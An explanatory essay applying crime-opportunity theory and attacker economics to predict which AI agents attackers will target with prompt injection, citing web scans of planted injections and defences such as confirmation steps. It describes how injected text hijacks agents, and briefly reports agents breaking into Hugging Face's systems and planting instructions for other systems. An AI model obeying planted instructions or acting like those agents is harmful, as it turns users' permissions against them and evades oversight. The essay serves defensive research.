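# Which AI agents will attackers target with prompt injection? Predictions from crime-opportunity theory

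## Prompt injection and the theory of crime opportunities

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them as though its user or owner had written them. If the software is a chatbot that only answers questions, the result is usually an odd or embarrassing answer. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, sending email, running code or making payments. Hijacking an agent is more serious because the attacker can then use those tools.

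Much security research is about whether a given attack can work. Defenders with limited budgets also need to know which deployments real attackers will target, and whether those attackers will give up or switch to another deployment when one becomes harder to hijack. A deployment here means one agent as installed for a particular use, with its own data, permissions and sources of text. Criminologists have studied similar questions about burglars and car thieves for decades. Their answers are known as crime-opportunity theory, a family of theories that explain crime more by the situations offenders encounter than by the offenders' character.

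### Direct and indirect injection

Suppose the owner of an online shop has told its customer-service agent to talk only about kettles. A visitor asks the agent to stop discussing kettles and write a limerick about otters. If the agent writes it, the visitor has carried out a direct prompt injection, in which the person talking to the agent supplies the conflicting instruction.

Now suppose a customer asks her own agent to read the shop's reviews and pick a kettle. One reviewer has added a line asking any AI system that reads the page to end its answer with a limerick about otters. The customer gets her recommendation, followed by a limerick. This is indirect prompt injection. The instruction came from outside content, and the customer neither wrote it nor saw it. Indirect injection matters more for crime than direct injection because it lets a stranger use someone else's permissions.

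Prompt injection works because the owner's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page all enter the language model as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers label the parts and train the model to give the owner's part more weight. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the weighting is only a tendency learned in training; nothing enforces it. Database programmers had a similar problem and largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and it isn't obvious what one would look like, since people often want an agent to act on what it reads, as when a user reasonably asks it to do what their landlord requests in an email.

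Attackers have adjusted as models have improved. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attack could be as simple as adding an instruction to a Wikipedia page, and models of the time often followed it. Newer models mostly resist such attacks. The attacks that now work best resemble social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack disguised as routine office correspondence that succeeded half the time in testing. That figure covers one attack on one product with one user request, so it doesn't show how often injection works in general. Filters struggle to catch such messages because doing so means recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

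A hijacked agent can usually do serious damage only if its deployment combines private data, content that outsiders can write, and a way to act or send data out. OpenAI uses a two-part version of this, in which an attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). An agent can't leak private data if it holds none or has no way to send it out. However, an agent that can delete files or spend money can do harm without access to private data.

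Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI reports that the model refuses in most of the cases the company knows about. For the rest, it added a check that either shows the user the information about to be sent or blocks the transmission. The check acts on the sink, where the information would leave, and not on the source, so an attacker can fool the agent and still fail to get the information.

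### Offenders, targets and guardians

Routine activity theory is the best-known of the opportunity theories. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in 1979 to explain why American crime rates had changed so much since the Second World War. Felson and Ronald Clarke later set it out for practitioners in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (1998). A predatory crime, they wrote, can occur only when a likely offender and a suitable target come together in time and space without a capable guardian. The theory takes the supply of offenders as given and explains crime by the presence of suitable targets and the absence of guardians.

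Crime can rise without anyone becoming more inclined to commit it. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of annual burglary rates in the 1960s and 1970s was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year. Sets had become light enough to carry off, and more homes stood empty in the daytime as women took full-time jobs. By the same reasoning, prompt injection could grow quickly without any new attackers, because more people give agents access to their inboxes and stop watching what the agents do.

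The theory refers to targets rather than victims because a burglar, for example, is after the television, and its owner is normally somewhere else. Four properties, which criminologists abbreviate as VIVA, make a target suitable to an offender: value, inertia (how hard the thing is to move), visibility and access. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) reviews the field and finds online counterparts for all four. Even inertia applies, since a very large file is awkward to steal. On value, it cites research on stolen email accounts, in which intruders searched the mailboxes for words like "bank" and "money". Those intruders judged the accounts' value after breaking in, which matters for any theory in which attackers choose targets by value beforehand.

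Guardians in this theory are usually neighbours, doormen or co-workers rather than police officers, and they deter crime just by being nearby. Later criminologists added two more kinds of controller: place managers, who run the setting where the crime would happen, and handlers, who have some hold over the offender. For an indirect injection, the guardian might be a user who reads what the agent is about to send, or software that does the same. The place manager is whoever runs the review site, mail service or code repository where the planted text sits. The handler is harder to find, because an anonymous attacker on another continent may have a parent or an employer who would disapprove, but nobody defending the agent can reach them. Presence alone isn't enough for any of the three, though; a guardian also has to be capable of stepping in. A user who clicks "approve" on everything offers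 little protection, and much of the appeal of an agent is that its user can be absent.

### How offenders choose, and how to put them off

The rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish in the 1980s, describes how offenders make decisions, which routine activity theory mostly leaves out. It assumes that people offend on purpose to get something they want, but not that they calculate well. According to Felson and Clarke, offenders weigh a few benefits and risks at a time, with poor information and little patience, and think far more about the chance that someone will stop them on the spot than about eventual punishment.

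The choice of target also depends heavily on the exact offence. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration, a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and someone who wants to get home takes whatever is easiest to start. All three commit the same crime in law. "Prompt injection" is a similarly broad category. Someone after saved passwords, someone after free advertising and someone who wants to embarrass a company would each choose different agents.

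Researchers have tested crime-opportunity theory by driving burglars around and asking why they would choose one house over another. No comparable study of people who inject prompts seems to exist, and the evidence on computer criminals in general is poor. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found that many studies relied on students and young people reporting their own minor offences, and that technically skilled attackers were largely out of reach. One survey it describes went to about 59,000 account holders of services that knock websites offline for a fee, and drew 821 partial responses. When asked to rate their own skill from 1 to 10, respondents most often chose 10, followed by 1.

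Situational crime prevention, the practical side of the rational choice perspective, changes a setting so that a specific crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. In 1998 it had four groups of measures, one for each of these aims and a fourth for removing excuses. The psychologist Richard Wortley had noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment set off violence in prisons and pubs, and the POP Center's *Step 40*, part of a manual for police analysts, records his complaint that situational prevention had neglected such provocations. Cornish and Clarke responded in 2003 with a chart of 25 techniques, reprinted in Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*, that added a fifth group for reducing provocations. The physical and online examples below come from Ife and colleagues. The agent column extends them by analogy and has not been evaluated.

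| Aim | Physical setting | Online | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase effort | Site security | Automatic software patches | Training the model to disregard instructions in web pages |
| Increase risk | CCTV | Identity checks at money-transfer services | Records that tie planted text to an account |
| Reduce reward | Remote locking of stolen phones | Backups that spare a victim from paying ransom | A confirmation step before data leaves |
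| Reduce provocations | Crowd control at venues | Fast removal of abusive posts | A dependable way for site owners to turn agents away |
| Remove excuses | Roadside speed signs | Clear, enforced rules on social networks | Published rules against hidden text in job applications |

Reducing provocations and removing excuses won't do much against someone who injects prompts for money, but these measures are still worth considering because money is not the only motive. Edwards and colleagues also list revenge, curiosity, the challenge of beating a security system, and a belief that the act is socially acceptable. For example, a job applicant who hides a note to the screening software in a CV may well think that everybody does it.

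### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

The standing objection to all of this is that it moves crime around without preventing any. Criminologists call such movement displacement, and Felson and Clarke distinguish five forms. Each has a plausible version for agents:

- **Target:** the attacker leaves a company whose agent now resists and tries a company whose agent doesn't.
- **Place:** the planted text moves from a well-moderated review site to a neglected forum.
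- **Time:** the attacker waits for a weekend, when nobody reads the alerts.
- **Method:** a crude instruction gives way to a convincing fake email.
- **Offence:** the attacker abandons agents and goes back to phishing people.

How much displacement to expect depends on whether opportunity causes crime. Looking back in 2012, Clarke explained why he and his colleagues could not avoid this question. If opportunity only determines when and where a crime happens, closing off one opportunity moves the crime to another, whereas if opportunity is a cause, closing it off should reduce crime overall. Clarke and Felson had concluded that it is a cause. Their rule for individual cases, which follows from rational choice, is that offenders will shift only when the benefits of shifting outweigh the drawbacks.

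Evaluations of physical crime have mostly found displacement to be partial or absent. Ife and colleagues observe, however, that relocating an online operation is effectively free. The owner of a blacklisted server can change its address and carry on. If displacement depends on how easy it is to move, findings about physical places such as car parks won't automatically transfer to networks.

Prevention can also reduce crime beyond the targets that a measure directly protects, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Felson and Clarke describe a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England. The operator put real cameras on two buses and dummies on three, and vandalism by schoolchildren dropped across the whole fleet, probably because offenders knew about the cameras but not which buses had them. An attacker who can't tell which agents have a new defence might be put off in the same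 way. But this would only work if each attempt took enough effort or risk that attackers wouldn't simply try every agent.

### The agent as target and the agent as offender

Criminologists have recently become interested in AI agents for a different reason, and the two lines of work are easy to confuse. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) adopts Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas's classification of crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Prompt injection is a crime against AI in which a human offender chooses the target, and it often becomes a crime with AI when that same offender uses the hijacked agent against its user.

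*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) is the fullest application of opportunity theory to AI agents so far. It covers deviance by agents, a term Lemieux and Abouzeid prefer to "crime" because they decline to attribute criminal intent to software. They coded 18 incidents from 2026 in which agents broke rules without anyone directing them to. In the most serious, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The theory's three controllers fit this case well. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning (handler), the internal package repository gave them a route to the internet (place manager), and Hugging Face's security software detected the signals but did not wake anyone (guardian).

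That analysis treats the agent as the offender, and leaked credentials and other people's servers as the targets. Lemieux and Abouzeid excluded incidents of human-directed misuse, and they claim only that the theory's structure matches the record, without testing causation. Their results therefore can't show how a human attacker chooses among agents. In one of their incidents, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, some agents planted instructions for other automated systems to read. This is close to prompt injection, with software as both attacker and target. If it becomes common, the assumption that attackers are people with limited time and patience will need to be reconsidered.

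### Does the theory work without shared place and time?

Routine activity theory was developed to explain crime in physical places, and whether it applies online has been disputed for two decades. Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, accepted that its core concepts could largely be adapted, but argued that the virtual and physical worlds differ too much for the theory to be applied wholesale. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, identify two objections in his argument: online places are volatile and have no real distance between them, and online time lacks the orderly rhythm of a working day. These objections are serious because the theory bases its predictions on routines. It can predict which houses burglars will hit because people leave home at known hours and burglars pass some streets more than others. Routines could not be used to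 predict targets if every target were equally near to every offender at every moment.

One reply is that an offender and a target can meet without being present at the same time. Miró-Llinares and Moneva note that an offender can fix an action in place online for victims to encounter later. They had phishing emails and the like in mind, but the description also fits indirect prompt injection very well, since the text stays on a page until an agent visits it.

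Distance still matters online, too. Ife and colleagues, crediting Yar himself with the observation, point out that a page many links away from anywhere is remote in practice, and that malicious pages do nothing until somebody visits them. Agents arguably have firmer routines than people do. An agent that sorts an inbox every morning, or consults the same few documentation sites whenever it writes code, regularly returns to the same sources, and an attacker can work out which ones. Yar's objection looks weaker for prompt injection than for most online crime, though this conclusion is inferred from how agents work and nobody has measured it.

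*Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) tested the theory on a sample of 9,161 people to study who falls victim to six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility clearly affected who became a victim. The effects of accessibility and guardianship by people varied by crime, while technical guardianship and the target's value had almost no effect. Lemieux and Abouzeid reasonably count this as partial vindication of the theory, but the two factors with almost no effect are the ones most people would use to guess which agent an attacker will target.

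The result may still be consistent with rational choice, because much online crime is sent out in bulk. An offender who sends the same lure to a million people hasn't assessed any of them, so a target's value can't affect who is hit. If this is right, value should predict little about injections planted for any passing agent, and a good deal more about attacks on one chosen organisation. The survey can't confirm this because it covered victims, not offenders' decisions.

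As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether routine activity theory or the rational choice perspective predicts which agents attackers target with prompt injection. The closest study is probably Holt et al.'s *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks*, which applied routine activity theory to attacks on Dutch websites. Holt et al. criticise earlier work for treating motivation as a constant, when it may vary with the opportunities and guardianship around a target. Websites resemble agents in that attackers select them, but a website doesn't read planted text and then act on it with its owner's permissions.

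## A model of target choice: effort, reward and risk

Effort, reward and risk are too vague to predict which agent an attacker will choose. An agent that pays invoices offers more reward than one that summarises articles, but it may also be harder to hijack, and routine activity theory has no scale for weighing the extra reward against the extra effort. One way to weigh them is to express effort, reward and risk in dollars and calculate the average profit from an attack.

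### What an attack earns

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on a web page and waits for agents to read it. The income depends on how many agents read the page, what share of them obey, what each success is worth, and how much of that worth the attacker can turn into spendable money. The outgoings are the cost of preparing the attack, any extra cost for each target, and whatever the attacker should expect to lose through getting caught or blocked. Together:

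> Expected gain = (agents reached × success rate × value per success × share cashed out) − fixed cost − (agents reached × cost per target) − expected loss from being caught or blocked

The fixed cost and the cost per target represent effort, the value multiplied by the share cashed out represents reward, and the last term represents risk. The success rate also partly reflects effort, because an attacker has to make more attempts against an agent that usually refuses.

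These are averages over all attempts, including the failures. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, stresses that the average must include failures, as well as the cost of finding victims and getting the money out. An attack that made one person rich may still lose money for most people who try it. He also argues that the cost is never quite zero. If it were, attackers would hit every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is.

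The model has a separate term for the share cashed out because an attacker who gains access still has to turn it into money. Herley's example is the stolen bank password. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so the thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is good for one or two transactions at most. Stolen credentials reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, which would make sense if passwords are easy to steal in bulk but mules are hard to recruit. An attacker who hijacks an agent has a similar problem. If the agent sends out a confidential merger plan, the attacker still has to find someone willing to buy it from a stranger.

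*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter formula for software attacks in general. It multiplies the profit per exploit by the number of people affected, then subtracts the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. This formula counts only successful attacks, includes cashing out in profit, and has no term for getting caught. Prompt injection needs the longer version because the same text can work on one agent and fail on another. The longer version also separates the two terms that a defender can change most directly: training the model lowers the success rate, and a confirmation step before payment lowers the share cashed out.

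The shorter formula does show the role of fixed costs clearly. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software even though it is the best defended.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy. A planted page costs $200 to prepare, and 10,000 payment agents read it. The attack works on 0.2% of them, which is 20 agents, and each success is worth $40. That makes $800, of which the attacker manages to cash out half. After the $200 cost, the gain is $200. (The cost per target and the risk of getting caught are both zero here.)

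Suppose the vendor retrains the model and the success rate drops to 0.05%. Five attacks succeed, and the attacker cashes out $100 but loses $100 overall. A security tester would still be right to call these agents vulnerable, but nobody would attack them this way for profit. The attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.1%.

This is a broadcast attack, one planted where any agent may read it, without a particular victim in mind. An aimed attack is prepared for a single known deployment or organisation. Suppose a different attacker spends $2,000 on an aimed attack against one company's coding agent. The attack has a 5% chance of success, success would give access worth $100,000, and the attacker could cash out half of that.

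| | Broadcast, before retraining | Broadcast, after retraining | Aimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Value per success | $40 | $40 | $100,000 |
| Share cashed out | Half | Half | Half |
| Expected income | $400 | $100 | $2,500 |
| Cost | $200 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Expected gain | $200 | −$100 | $500 |

The aimed attack has the highest expected gain, but it fails 19 times out of 20, and an attacker who can afford only five attempts has a 77% chance of failing every time. Its margin is also thin. If a confirmation step cut the share cashed out from half to a quarter, the original broadcast attacker would break even and the aimed attacker would lose $750 on average. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000 worth of servers and accounts would also wipe out the aimed attacker's $500 expected gain.

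### Broadcast and aimed attacks

The distinction between broadcast and aimed attacks comes from work on ordinary cybercrime. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) wanted to explain why most of the internet's nearly two billion users came to no harm even though they neglected basic security. He separated scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a news report on his talk, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million once the infrastructure exists.

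Mass attacks reach far more people for the same money than attacks that give each victim personal attention. Herley uses the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, would reach 386 people for $2,800. Personal attention does raise the success rate. In one phishing experiment he cites, personalised messages worked 72% of the time and generic ones 16%. But if the spammers could get that 4.5-fold improvement, it would be worth only about two thousandths of a cent per recipient, which is too little to pay for any human attention.

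An aimed attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average. In Herley's analysis, an aimed attack beats a broadcast attack on the same budget only if its advantage in success rate multiplied by its advantage in value exceeds the broadcast attack's advantage in reach. The invented example fails this test. Its aimed attack succeeds 25 times as often as the broadcast one, and each success is worth 2,500 times as much, for a product of 62,500. But $2,000 would also pay for ten planted pages. If each page reached 10,000 new agents, the broadcast attacker would reach 100,000 times as many targets as the aimed attacker and gain $2,000. The coding agent would have to be worth $160,000 to match that. However, there may not be 100,000 suitable payment agents to reach, and aimed attacks look better once a broadcast attacker runs out of new ones.

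According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, targeted attacks need value to be concentrated in a few targets and visible from outside. Wealth is concentrated, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. The power to do damage is probably concentrated too, with a few agents controlling payments or production servers and a great many summarising documents. Visibility is more of a problem for the attacker, who may learn that a company uses a certain agent but not whether it can spend money unsupervised.

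Herley's later paper quantifies this difficulty. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then needs outward signs that are about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. For comparison, a mammogram gives a positive result about 14.5 times as often in women who have cancer as in women who don't, even after decades of work on the test. Attackers also can't learn what profitable victims look like until they have had plenty of them. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls the wasted attempts false positives and shows that as good victims become rarer, the fraction of them that a scammer can profitably attack drops dramatically.

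Herley and Dinei Florêncio argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that someone attacking a million accounts can't look for the weakest link in each, although security people often assume that an attacker will find it. A dog's name might unlock the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. Similarly, an agent could have a serious flaw for years without anybody exploiting it, because nobody had a good enough reason to look.

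That protection depends on victims being hard to study individually, and Carlini and colleagues argue that language models are making this easier. Attackers have had to choose between treating many victims identically and studying one closely, but a model that reads victims' files could let them study many closely. They tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300 passwords, while a language model found over 600 with fewer false alarms. The scanner cost $1.50 and the model $60 to $100, so the extra expense would pay off if a password were worth more than about 40 cents. A stronger model, given each employee's correspondence, inferred that one of them was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

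Carlini and colleagues considered some of these attacks too expensive to scale in 2025, but their argument only requires prices to keep falling. If software did the preparation in the invented example for $200 instead of $2,000, the aimed attack would gain $2,300. More importantly, the value at which an aimed attack breaks even would fall from $80,000 to $8,000, and presumably many more deployments are worth $8,000 than $80,000. Broadcast and aimed attacks would become harder to tell apart, and being an unremarkable target would offer less protection.

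### What makes an agent worth stealing from

The formula needs a value for each success, and criminologists have studied what thieves value. In *Hot Products*, Clarke (1999) thought that the older VIVA list neglected the thief's motive and what happens to the goods afterward. He replaced it with CRAVED: concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. Newman and Clarke later discussed the list in relation to information as a hot product. The table extends it to agents, where the "goods" are whatever the agent can reach or do. The agent column is based on analogy, not on data about attackers.

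| Attribute | Stolen goods | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Concealable | A stolen car that looks like every other car | The agent finishes the user's task, and the theft looks like part of it |
| Removable | Small, light items | The agent already has a way to send data or money out |
| Available | Cars parked on the street overnight | The agent regularly reads text that strangers can write |
| Valuable | Jewellery | Payment powers, passwords, access to servers |
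| Enjoyable | Cigarettes, alcohol, trainers | Publicity or amusement from making an agent misbehave |
| Disposable | Goods with a ready second-hand market | Money or passwords, rather than documents that need a specialist buyer |

Most of these fit into the formula. Availability affects how many agents the attack reaches, concealability affects the risk, and disposability roughly corresponds to the share cashed out. Clarke suspected that disposability might be the critical one. He cites a study in which police posed as buyers of stolen cars, and car theft nearby went up. Ferraris and Rolls-Royces were rarely stolen in the United States, probably because they are easy to recognise and the illegal market for them is tiny. If the same is true of AI agents, the ones with the most valuable access won't necessarily attract the most attacks.

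The ranking also depends on the thief's purpose. Of 121 car models sold in the United States in the mid-1980s, the Volkswagen Cabriolet was stripped for parts most often but ranked 77th for thefts in which the owner never got the car back. A single ranking of the "most attractive agents" would probably be as misleading as a single ranking of cars.

CRAVED may also describe what attackers take better than it describes whom they attack. *Potential Refinements for Routine Activity Theory*, an interview study with cybersecurity experts about data theft from organisations, separates the choice of target from the choices made during the attack. In the interviews, routine activity theory seemed at least as relevant to what thieves did during an attack as to how they and their targets first came together. The study relies on experts' impressions of offenders rather than offenders' own accounts. Still,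 a broadcast attacker could well hijack whatever agents turn up and only then find out which have anything worth taking.

### Attackers who avoid work

The model so far describes a single decision, but over time an attacker also has to decide when to replace a method that still works. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) consider an attacker who already has a working exploit, which brings in less income as computer owners install patches. A new exploit would open up more machines but has a large upfront cost, so the attacker does best to keep using the old one until the extra income justifies that cost. The wait is longer when the new exploit is expensive to build or mostly opens machines that the old one could already open.

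If this is right, mass attackers should use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. Allodi and colleagues tested this against attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether both used the same vulnerability. Pairs that did were the most common kind in every category of software. Even among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it.

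The clearest exception supports the theory. Attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, but the published code for one was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no extra work to build. The results for server software were less clear, and the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines came under attack. The pattern also has other possible explanations. For example, perhaps very few people have the skill to write exploits, and those people are busy. Allodi and colleagues think the active underground market in exploits is evidence against this, but they couldn't rule it out.

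Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for prompt injection. The first is that defences spread slowly. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that patches can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines, but the vendor of a hosted agent can update the language model for every customer at once. An injection's income might therefore stop suddenly instead of fading, and two years would be a long time for one to keep working. The second assumption is that new attacks are expensive. As the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, the model stops predicting any delay, and the attacker might as well use every exploit. Writing a sentence certainly takes less work than writing an exploit, but finding one that reliably fools a current language model may still take a lot of work.

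### Five predictions

The model is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. It makes at least five predictions about attackers who want money:

1. **Attackers will reuse a few templates.** An old template costs nothing until it stops working, and a new one takes effort to write and test. If most malicious injections turned out to be original, the prediction would fail. Reuse is only weak evidence in its favour, though, because pranksters copy each other too.
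2. **Easily monetised goals will come first.** Attackers should try to divert payments and steal saleable passwords before they go after documents that need a particular buyer. A run of profit-seeking attacks on material with no obvious market would count against this.
3. **Widely used agents will come first, even if they are somewhat harder to hijack.** With the same preparation cost and value per success, an agent with ten times as many users remains the better target until its success rate is ten times lower. Cheap automated research could undermine this prediction, since it lets attackers prepare for rarely used agents as well. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues had a language model inspect 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. For $270 it found 19 real vulnerabilities, three of them severe. They judged that this would not yet pay.
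4. **Few criminals will switch to prompt injection while deceiving people still pays.** An attack has to beat the attacker's existing income, and merely making a profit isn't enough. If the $200 and the week's work behind the invented planted page would earn $300 from phishing, a gain of $200 is a reason to carry on phishing. Established fraud groups moving to injection while their old income held up would be evidence against the prediction.
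5. **Attacks will be concentrated on a few deployments.** Aimed attackers should keep returning to the few that are worth the effort, and broadcast attacks should mostly hit agents that read a lot of open content. This one is easy to confirm by accident. If 100 attackers each picked one of 10,000 deployments at random, about 99% of deployments would escape, and it would look as though attackers were being choosy. A proper test has to find more repeat attacks than chance and exposure would produce.

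Researchers can check the first two with scans of public web pages, which show what attackers plant. Checking the other three requires records of which deployments were attacked and, for switching, some idea of what the offenders did before. Controlled tests can measure the success rate in the formula, but the share cashed out is much harder to observe.

### Objections to the model

Most criminals probably don't do calculations like these, and the rational choice perspective never assumed that they did. Allodi and colleagues assume only that attackers won't build something new while the old method gives a "satisfactory result". Losses also select for profitable choices, since people who keep paying for unprofitable attacks eventually run out of money. That selection takes time, however, and prompt injection is new. Someone who reads that an attack succeeded half the time in a test may expect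 the same in practice and waste months finding out otherwise. The model should therefore fit established crimes like phishing better than it fits the first few years of attacks on agents.

Pranksters and protesters are harder to accommodate because they aren't after money, but the formula can include them if "value" means attention or satisfaction. Herley notes that an attacker who only wants recognition has succeeded as soon as they get in, so they have nothing to cash out. They should prefer agents with a large audience, such as a well-known company's public chatbot, even if those agents hold nothing worth stealing. Holt et al. studied this link between motive and target in website defacement. The motive has to be settled first, from what the planted text is meant to achieve, because an analyst who can choose it after seeing the attack can explain any attack. The five predictions cover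 only attackers who want money, so a dataset full of pranks neither supports nor refutes most of them.

State-backed groups are a more serious problem for the model. They can spend heavily on a single target and may never need to sell what they take. Carlini and colleagues exclude them because they already have all the resources they need. Allodi and colleagues model only mass attackers, noting that highly targeted groups account for a small fraction of attacks, but that fraction could still do a large share of the damage. One could give a state secret a dollar value and run the formula, but nobody outside the agency concerned would know what number to use. It seems better to accept that the model doesn't cover these groups. A defence ministry or a chip designer shouldn't assume it is safe because the model gives attackers an expected gain below zero, and the traditional advice to prepare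 for a determined attacker still applies to it.

The last objection is to the underlying theory. *Routine Activities Theory?* (Steinmetz, 2025, *Victims & Offenders*) argues that "suitable target" and "capable guardian" are potentially circular. Any agent that attackers hijack can be called a suitable target without a capable guardian, and any agent they leave alone can be called unsuitable or guarded, so no outcome could prove the explanation wrong. Defining suitability by what the offender perceives doesn't help, the article adds, because the theory then becomes indistinguishable from rational choice or deterrence theory. It recommends treating routine activity theory as an "approach", a framework for describing crime, rather than as a stand-alone causal theory.

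Measuring suitability before the attacks happen removes the circularity. A researcher could take 50 deployments in January and record how much outside text each one reads, how often a standard set of injections succeeds against it, and how much money it can move without approval. The formula would turn these measurements into a ranking, which the researcher could compare in December with the attacks that had occurred. The other half of the criticism, that the formula is a rational choice model, is correct. Routine activity theory contributes a list of things to measure, which is close to the role Steinmetz recommends for it.

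Even then, the researcher would have to measure protection as carefully as value. Clarke warns that theft figures reflect both what thieves want and what they can take, because people lock up their most precious things. The payment agent ranked first in January might go untouched all year because its owner also knew it was valuable and had a person approve every transfer.

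## What scans of the public web and security telemetry have found

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of that kind. It would require records of attacks on known deployments, which companies have little reason to release. Researchers have instead searched archived web pages for text written to give AI systems orders, and security companies have described what their products detect (telemetry). This evidence shows fairly well what people plant and why, but it shows much less about which agents read the text and almost nothing about whether they obeyed.

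### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of known injections and found 27,860 matches across the pages. Many were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, mostly by grouping similar cases and inspecting examples. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

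Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help describe injections but can't show how common they are, because the researchers searched only for material that matched the phrases.

About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical notes that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. The reviewers accepted every header match without checking it, reasoning that the matched phrases have no ordinary use there.

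In the Common Crawl part, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supplied for publication, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. This doesn't look much like a criminal slipping a line into somebody else's review page. Here the place manager, who is supposed to discourage crime, usually wrote the injection. (Operators can be criminals too, of course, and a fraudster may find it easier to set up a site than to get a comment past a moderator.)

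The researchers inferred each injection's aim from its text. The rows below add up to more than the total because one injection can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
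| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Most of the first row consists of requests for gibberish. Khodayari and colleagues classify these as offensive, but they are often aimed at scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, and a site operator who feeds gibberish to a scraper probably sees it as defence. Aims that would interest a criminal are much rarer. There are 157 attempts to make the AI run a command, such as one that deletes a database. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine target the system's standing instructions, which would be hard to sell, and four target other secrets. Diverting payments isn't on the list of aims.

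Much of the text had been in place for a long time. The Internet Archive held year-old copies of 89% of the Common Crawl pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. The work-averse attacker described in the previous section would also leave old text in place, but only while they gained something from it. Few of the injections worked when researchers tested a sample on 13 language models. A site owner who adds the text as a protest doesn't have the attacker's reason to check whether it works.

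### Repeated and newer scans

Google published a study of Common Crawl in April 2026. Google searched archives of two to three billion pages each for common injection phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

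A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and the example Google presents was a website author's experiment. Researchers published more advanced methods of data theft in 2025, but Google didn't find attackers using them in significant numbers. Several sites contained instructions meant to make an assistant delete its user's files. Google thought these were unlikely to succeed and attributed most of them to people who were experimenting or joking.

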